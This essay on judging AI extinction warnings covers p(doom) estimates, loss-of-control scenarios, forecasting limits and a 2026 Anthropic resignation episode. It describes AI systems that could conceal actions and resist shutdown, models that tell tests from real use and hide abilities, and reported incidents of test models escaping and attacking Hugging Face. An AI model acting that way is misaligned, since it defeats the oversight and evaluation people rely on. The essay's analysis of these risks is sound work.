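# Judging AI Doomsday Scenarios When Nobody Knows the Outcome

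## AI doomsday claims and why they are hard to check

AI doomsday claims are statements that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Researchers have made them for years, and some now come from people who build the most advanced systems. Many include the person's estimate of the probability of doom, called p(doom) in the field's slang, though people differ on what counts as doom. The estimates also vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

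In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. He was writing in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Hubinger added that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than the best human experts to pursue the aims its developers intend.

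The outcome in September 2036 won't show whether Hubinger's estimate was right. If everyone is alive, that fits his claim, which left a chance of up to 90% for this result. If everyone is dead, nobody will be around to check the forecast, and a single event could not show whether 10% or 60% was the better estimate anyway. The Axios journalists who called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" were right about validation, but a reader can still appraise a warning by asking what it means, whether the steps in its argument hold and where its number came from.

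### The main routes to catastrophe

In the simplest scenario, someone with destructive aims uses a capable AI system to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and the system works as its makers intended. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI might let one motivated person do work that once took a team of experts and large resources. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

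People could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. Developers train a system instead of writing out its aims, and training can instil the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a toy case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This error is harmless in a game, but it would matter a great deal in a system that could plan, conceal its actions and resist shutdown, because extra resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. For loss of control to occur, the system would also need a tendency to use those abilities against human intentions, and people would have to give it the access and opportunity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that a system could do all this without being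 conscious or hostile, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power.

AI that speeds up its own development is better thought of as an accelerant of the other routes. In the strong version, recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which helps to build a better one still. Safety tests, laws and scientific understanding all take human time, and capabilities might outrun them. Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem as a gap:

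G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the ability of AI systems at time t to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, restrain and interrupt those systems. The formula is shorthand, since nobody has a unit for either quantity. A growing gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary at the start.

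In the remaining route, people lose control gradually, without a sudden disaster. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems one at a time. Each handover looks sensible, but eventually people no longer control their collective future and have no realistic way to regain that control, though they might still live in comfort. This is called disempowerment. If it is permanent, it counts as an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Disempowerment would not make Hubinger's claim true, because that claim was about killing.

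An argument that any of these routes would lead to extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some can adapt even to terrible conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in such an argument is not evidence for the others. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, argues that killing everyone would not be easy.

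### Why ordinary checks fail

People usually check a risk estimate against past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks up how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting frequency. But AI has never caused an extinction, and no other technology has caused a human one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) review the substitutes that forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

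Scientists can sometimes estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has ended human civilisation, for example, but they can estimate the chance of one doing so. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how energy relates to frequency, so they can extend the curve to impacts that nobody has seen. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. Nobody has a comparable curve from small AI accidents to the end of the world, and building one would involve modelling how governments and companies behave.

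Extinction could also happen only once. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed the next aircraft. Grey and Segerie point out that an existential catastrophe, by definition, rules out this kind of learning from failure. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked statistically either. Anyone can test a weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" by collecting a hundred days with that forecast and counting the wet ones, but nobody can collect a hundred decades like the coming one.

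Doomsday claims are also hard to check because they concern systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger calls the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*; the worry is about future systems that improve themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which does not contradict a claim about future systems. The following summer, models under internal test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Those incidents do not prove the claim either, so both sides have to extrapolate. The claim would still be hard to check once such a system was built, because some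 models can already tell a test from real use, and a dangerous ability might stay hidden until after release.

A good track record on events such as elections and wars is very weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate small probabilities, though people usually rely on it when they cannot check the forecast itself. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of anything rarer. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A judge would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster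 would get the better score. With a floor of 10% instead of 1%, the judge would need roughly two million, which is still more than anyone will ever make.

AI forecasting has barely begun to build a track record, even on ordinary questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Governments still have to decide when to act, and the *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

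### What a probability means when there is nothing to count

Much of the disagreement over p(doom) comes from using the word "probability" for both frequencies and credences. A frequency is a count, such as the bus coming late on 20 of the last 100 mornings. A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone can be 70% sure that a friend will accept a particular job offer without having counted anything, since the friend will get that offer only once. The statement is still meaningful, and other people can argue with it.

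Hubinger's 10% is a credence, which risk scientists interpret as the assessor's degree of belief given what the assessor knows. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) relays their advice to compare such figures with coin tosses or dice rolls. For example, someone who gives the catastrophe a 12.5% probability thinks it is as likely as getting three heads in a row from a fair coin.

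The distinction explains why the warnings sound so different inside and outside the laboratories. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People expect a plane's risk figure to rest on tests and flight records, but a 10% p(doom) rests only on judgement. The figure is still not reassuring, since few people would board a new aircraft if its engineer could say only that the risk was "perhaps one in ten".

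Statisticians disagree about how to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts two approaches. A frequentist, who relies on observed data, may put the probability at zero. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability assigned before seeing the data, and arrives at a figure above zero. But the frequentist approach would also have given zero for a nuclear meltdown the day before the first one, and the reliability of the Bayesian estimate depends on the reasons for choosing the prior.

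Some sceptics reject any attempt to put a probability on AI doom. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records speakers arguing that a valid probability needs prior occurrences and known mechanisms, and that AI doom has neither, so any number for it is illegitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasting as an academic activity, but they deny that governments can use what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers" to justify costly policies. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has given an estimate of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

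This objection is a good reason not to treat 10% like an accident rate, but it doesn't justify dismissing the danger. If nobody has grounds for saying 10%, the same is true of "practically zero", and a government that ignores the danger is acting as if that second figure were correct.

Economists described this problem long before AI. In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk because it knows the chance of the ball landing in each pocket of the roulette wheel. Someone who opens the first restaurant in a town faces uncertainty. They know it could thrive, scrape by or close, but they have no way to look up the odds. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on the analysis of risks from advanced AI, uses Knight's idea in this sense, for events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937 about the price of copper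 and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability of such things, but that people had to act anyway.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on a model of how things work, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Parents face this when they argue about what a six-year-old should learn for the job market of 2045, since some of the jobs have no name yet. People who argue about AI face it too. *Dark Speculation* notes that nobody has imagined many of the possible harms, and standard probability theory assumes that one can at least state the events. AI researchers also disagree about the probabilities. In one large survey, their estimates of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) recounts in *Large language models put existential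 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

Anyone, including Hubinger and the reader, can still hold a credence. Deep uncertainty means that there is no probability that all sides would accept as the right one to plan with.

### Probability and odds

Odds are another way of writing a probability, and they make it much easier to work out what a piece of evidence should do to a belief. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. For a probability p:

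odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 10% equals odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts the odds back to a probability, so 1 to 9 becomes 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Odds of one to ten therefore mean a probability of about 9.1%, slightly less than one chance in ten. Bookmakers quote odds against an event, so their "9 to 1" is the same as 1 to 9 in this table.

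| Probability | Odds for the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 |

Odds also show how little we would learn from surviving the decade. Suppose one person puts the chance of doom within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right, which is odds of 1 to 1. Ten years pass and everyone is alive. The first person had given that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999. Multiplying each side of the odds by the matching probability gives 0.9 to 0.999, or 100 to 111. The reader's confidence in the first person falls from 50% to about 47%.

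Anyone who wants to judge the claim before 2036 has to do it without knowing the outcome, and the order of the steps matters. The first step is to find out why the warning exists and who gains from it. The next steps are to turn the warning into a question with a definite answer, check each link in the scenario, and settle on a starting probability. Reading the experts' estimates and working out what their disagreement means should come only after that. New evidence can then raise or lower the probability, and the last step is to decide what to do while people still disagree about it.

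## Where the warnings come from and why they spread

Warnings that thinking machines might destroy humanity are older than the companies that now build AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Ball recalls in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the physicist Stephen Hawking regularly gave the same warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger. But mass alarm came only in September 2026, after seven posts by a researcher almost unknown outside the industry.

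### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, most of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". In his third post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

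Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. He also suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to if the race went on.

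Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the third post, opening with "Jacob is correct here". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the reply with a count of 37.2 million views. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for "extreme caution". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei accepted Coxon's view of the problem but not the proposed solution. He had just published an essay on pacing AI development, in which he said that pacing did not mean a halt to training.

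These colleagues confirmed a claim about what people in the laboratories believe. Coxon's most quoted sentence is also about those beliefs, and Marcus accepts his account of them, though he thinks the extinction scenario is absurd. The colleagues' agreement is much weaker evidence that the belief is true than that people hold it, because they work together and often chose the job because they already worried about AI.

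*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Forlini (2026) gave a figure of over 150 million views on 10 September, and paddo gave 169 million on 13 September. However, X counts views, and one person can produce several. The largest totals also belong to the opening post, which announced the resignation and did not mention extinction. The post about AI killing everyone had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September, about a sixth of Forlini's figure for the same day.

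Politicians responded within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development, but he was already drafting it before Coxon posted. More surprisingly, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

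Security specialists were calmer. Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He would not predict the future, and he thought alignment looked much harder than his own work. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne doubted that defenders' methods, which were developed against human attackers who have to sleep, would hold against 10,000 AI agents working together. Both described a nearer problem that people know how to work on, and neither argued that Hubinger's number was wrong.

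### Why this warning spread when others had not

Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar message, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril," and his message drew about one million views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development. Since the message was old, only something that changed can explain its sudden spread.

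Several explanations are in circulation, and more than one can be true. They differ in what we should expect to see.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief among researchers | Insiders repeat the warning even when it costs them something |
| An old stock of machine stories | Warnings that resemble familiar plots do well in any year |
| Dread and vividness | Alarm jumps after a memorable incident |
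| Platforms and news | Nearly identical messages get very different audiences |
| Commercial interest | Warnings make the product look powerful and come when a company needs money |
| Organised campaigning | Journalists and allies know about the warning in advance |

Sincere belief explains why the warnings exist but does less to explain their timing, because the same people believed the same thing in 2024. One possible explanation is a preference cascade, in which people hide an opinion until enough others voice it, and then many speak at once. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz applied the term to the episode, and paddo argues that colleagues' replies drew the audience more than the message did. But the opinion was hardly hidden. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.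 Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that when a journalist accused Coxon of "doomer posting", he pointed to the chief executives' public statements.

Stories about intelligent machines are older still. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal grouped some 300 works under four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope machines will give them dominance over others, for example, but fear the machines will rise up against them. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes the hopeful side of the tradition, in which the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil promise an escape from the body and from death. These plots make a machine revolt easy to picture and probably give that scenario an advantage over gradual disempowerment, which has no villain or climax. But the plots were already familiar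 in 2024, so they don't by themselves explain any change since then.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic found that laypeople's sense of a risk depends heavily on dread, the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and on how new and poorly understood it seems. AI extinction scores high on both. These perceptions can change quickly. Slovic also observed that a small accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a signal of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant changed the nuclear industry even though it killed nobody directly.

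Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had earlier described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973) they asked people whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. Most people chose the first position because it is easier to think of words by their first letter, but the letters in the test are more common in the third. In a related error, the conjunction fallacy, a vividly detailed story may feel more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

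In September 2026, that summer's escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the breach at Hugging Face, were still in the news and gave people a vivid example. When Wired asked Coxon why his words had drawn so much attention, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the escapes. His answer fits the explanation based on dread and vividness, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people had good reason to worry more if the incidents were real evidence about the danger.

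Lichtenberg also points to opposition to data centres, a grievance unrelated to extinction. This opposition barely existed when Hinton and Leike resigned. It became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. People already angry with the industry may be more willing to believe the worst about it. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, similarly says that what is new is people's readiness to believe the message.

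Yet a different viral post shows that people were receptive to alarm about AI in February. That month Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published a warning that AI would automate almost all knowledge work. *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it drew more than 55 million views in 24 hours. Sharma's resignation drew about one million. Both appeared in the same month, so the public mood cannot explain the gap. Jobs are closer to most people than extinction is, but chance and how the platform spreads posts probably mattered as well.

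The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such a mechanism as an availability cascade, in which people who keep hearing a claim find it plausible and repeat it, making it more plausible to others. In the related information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement and adopt the conclusions they see others reach. Either can start with an arbitrary event, such as a large account happening to share an early post. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. The 169 million views are therefore no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma.

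The thread's launch was also partly organised. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would arrange. It could have given the thread a head start, but it does not explain what happened after the first hour, and Coxon could have planned the publicity and still been telling the truth.

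### The fear-marketing charge

The most popular sceptical explanation is that the warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can double as a sales pitch because they imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic claims a tried-and-true way to build hype and influence regulation. Marcus thinks every new warning brings in more investment, and that a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

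Many people read Hubinger's post as calculated because of its timing. Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and by late August it was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, Fortune (2026) reported.

Coxon's finances suggest that he wasn't trying to profit from his warnings. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI, and the publicity may help him if he becomes an independent commentator, which he told Wired he was considering. But someone trying to profit from a coming share sale would have stayed two more months, and would hardly have accused both companies of irresponsibility when leaving. Shumer, by contrast,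 was still running his company when he published his warning about jobs, and Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes the debate over whether his post was an advertisement.

Hubinger kept his job, so he passed no such test. But his post admits that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one, which would be awkward in an advertisement. The company's official statement to CBS was far more conventional and praised its safeguards. If a reader starts with even odds that the post is sincere rather than calculated, and thinks a sincere alignment lead is four times as likely as a calculating one to make that admission in public, the odds of sincerity rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The factor of four is the reader's own judgement, and the 80% concerns only whether Hubinger means what he wrote, so it doesn't change the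 probability of extinction.

Someone can also sincerely believe a warning that helps their employer. Marcus's complaint doesn't depend on anyone lying, since investors can respond to a sincere warning as eagerly as to a cynical one. Coxon's lost shares are therefore not evidence against this version of the charge. The best objection is that it explains too little. Bostrom's book appeared before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, so their marketing cannot be the source of the idea, though it may have helped spread it.

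Ball goes further and suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth. He says technology companies cultivated the image of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and the danger of those creations became further proof of their genius. This is hard to test because people who have deceived themselves behave just like sincere people. Both might give up shares, for example. Ball makes a stronger case when he criticises the press for assuming that the people who build a technology know best what it will do to the world. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

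Anthropic's managers appear to worry about money's influence on their own staff. Fortune reported that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons, making its stock worthless. One candidate admitted they would be unhappy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question may help the company choose people, but outsiders can't learn much from it because a noble answer is easy to give.

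### Who gains from reassurance

Reassurance also helps sell AI. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) writes that the death of humanity is not coming and that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something". He says the most magical age in human history is arriving instead. By his own test, that promise deserves at least as much suspicion as the warning, because it is the one that would persuade people to buy the product, finance the data centres and leave the industry alone. Google, for example, announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, and investors in such projects would lose a great deal if a government paused them.

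A single AI company can gain both by telling investors that its models are powerful enough to be dangerous and by telling customers that its safeguards are strong. Readers therefore can't tell from the financial motive alone whether to adjust their estimate of the danger up or down.

Sceptics without shares in AI have interests too, such as a reputation for seeing through hype or a newsletter to sell. They also make mistakes. Tenbarge repeated a report that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, less than half the time Coxon gave Axios. But Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and against a claim, made without real evidence, that he was a Democratic operative. Those errors would have helped Marcus's own side, so his correcting them is some reason to trust him.

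### What the public believes

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and extinction since 2023, and the answers depend heavily on the question. YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. Eleven days later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked how likely people thought extinction from AI was. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

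| Poll of US adults | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | In the two most concerned groups about AI ending the human race | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April 2023 | 2,444 | Extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely | 9% |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | In the two most concerned groups about AI ending the human race | 43% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | National poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

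The two polls from April 2023 are consistent, because a person can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, so the answers also depended on the time limit. Newspapers that report concern as expectation make the public look far more convinced than it is.

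The rise from 43% to 73% is not a reliable measure of changing opinion either. People can more easily agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than worry that it will end the human race, and Quinnipiac conducted its poll soon after the Coxon affair. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another September poll, but it asked people how large the risk was, so its result belongs in neither series.

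YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023 that AI would end humanity. In 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to its report *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups face the same AI systems, so the growing gap must have other causes, such as whom they trust, what they read or how they feel about the companies and the government. The gap alone does not show which group is reacting sensibly.

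Americans also divide by party on wider questions about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans, in a poll conducted on 18 to 21 September 2026. A US study by Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, and its statistical model explained only 8% of the differences between people. But that study combined 16 different worries into a total, and people with opposite politics can have the same total while worrying about different things.

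YouGov has also asked people whether they are concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race. Overall, 41% were concerned, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. Working in technology evidently does not make people much more fearful, which suggests that the alarm inside AI laboratories comes from something more specific to them, whether knowledge or culture.

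Other answers in the Quinnipiac poll count against the idea that the companies profit from public fear. 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to require independent safety standards even if these slowed development. If the warnings were meant to win over the public, they failed, though warnings aimed at investors might still have worked.

### How much a single event can move people

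*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a Harvard study of how people react when they hear the case for doom directly. It surveyed the audience of a book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

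About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed surveys both before and after it. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the range around 50% to the range around 70%.

That jump looks larger than it was because the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

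All groups started from similar estimates, but newcomers changed theirs the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, which is too few to establish a pattern. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, though many of them had known very little about the subject an hour earlier.

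This could be learning, since people who know least have most to learn, or equally persuasion, since they also have the fewest objections ready. The study cannot show which, because no comparison group heard a sceptic for the same hour. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting median of 50% was ten times that of AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and this speaker was one of the study's two authors. The result is good evidence that one event can raise a newcomer's estimate. It is also a reason to wait before settling on an estimate after a powerful talk on either side.

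### Whether doomsday news distracts from present harms

Many critics object mainly because the fear might crowd out other concerns. Tenbarge lists pollution from data centres, fake nude images and disinformation as harms that people suffer while the industry talks about the apocalypse. If attention is limited, more worry about extinction might mean less worry about these harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of harm today or a benefit. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern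 about immediate harms, which remained much greater throughout.

Opinion after the Coxon affair looks similar. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Fifty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, about the same share as in March.

The experiments settle the question only for how worried people are just after reading a headline. They do not measure how parliaments spend their time, what newspapers leave out or which research gets funding, and there an hour or a page given to one danger can't go to another. Critics can still make the complaint about institutions, but they need evidence about institutions to support it.

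### What the origin of a claim can show

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Suppose a fire alarm salesman tells a homeowner that the wiring in the house is dangerous. Because he earns a commission, his word is weaker evidence than a neighbour's would be. But if he points to a scorched socket, the socket is as good evidence as if the neighbour had found it. His motive is a reason to check his claim, but it doesn't show that the wiring is safe.

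Testimony differs from argument in that the listener has to rely on the speaker, so the speaker's honesty, knowledge and interests all affect how much weight it carries. A listener can examine the reasons given in an argument without trusting anyone.

Hubinger's post gave no calculation for his "more than 10%", so a reader who adopts the figure is relying on his judgment. He knows better than almost anyone whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and his admission on that subject embarrasses his employer, so it deserves considerable weight. His alignment work is also relevant to his forecast about the human species, but that forecast depends as well on how governments would respond, how wars and epidemics unfold and how people survive disasters. Marcus doubts that staff at AI companies have much expertise in such things.

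Coxon's unvested shares are a good reason to think he believes the warning. But his sincerity is limited evidence that the warning is right. That evidence also depends on how he formed the belief, and a sincere person can pick up a belief from colleagues who all read the same books.

Interests can distort a debate even when every argument in it is sound. A company that wants to look powerful can publicise facts about dangerous abilities, and one that wants to avoid regulation can publicise facts about failures and limits. Someone who hears only one selection will end up with the wrong overall picture, even though each fact is true. A speaker's motive is therefore a good guide to which facts may be missing, though it doesn't refute their argument. People with the opposite interest are often the quickest source for the missing facts.

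## Turning a warning into a question that can be answered

Within two days of Hubinger's post, news sites had published several versions of his claim. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news item, presented the figure as his personal estimate for the next ten years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) added that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributed the estimate to the wrong person and put the deadline six years too early, though the article itself had both right.

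Two people who have read different versions of a warning can argue without disagreeing. To avoid this, they need to agree on which outcome they mean, the time span, the conditions they are assuming, and what counts as caused by AI. Changing any of these can change a person's answer severalfold, even if their views about AI stay the same.

### The outcome

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, which collects published p(doom) figures, finds people answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. The broader outcomes include the narrower ones, so a consistent person's answers must satisfy

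P(extinction) ≤ P(extinction or permanent disempowerment) ≤ P(things go very badly)

Estimates can differ greatly depending on which outcome the question names. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasts of rare and distant events, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They gave a 6% chance of extinction, which the organisers defined as a world population below 5,000. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

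A low threshold has the opposite effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A headline that experts expect an AI disaster would be accurate, but readers would learn very little from it about extinction.

Researchers sometimes combine outcomes in one question on purpose. Katja Grace, who leads a series of surveys of AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". She concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Newspapers that report her results as "the risk of extinction" therefore probably overstate that risk.

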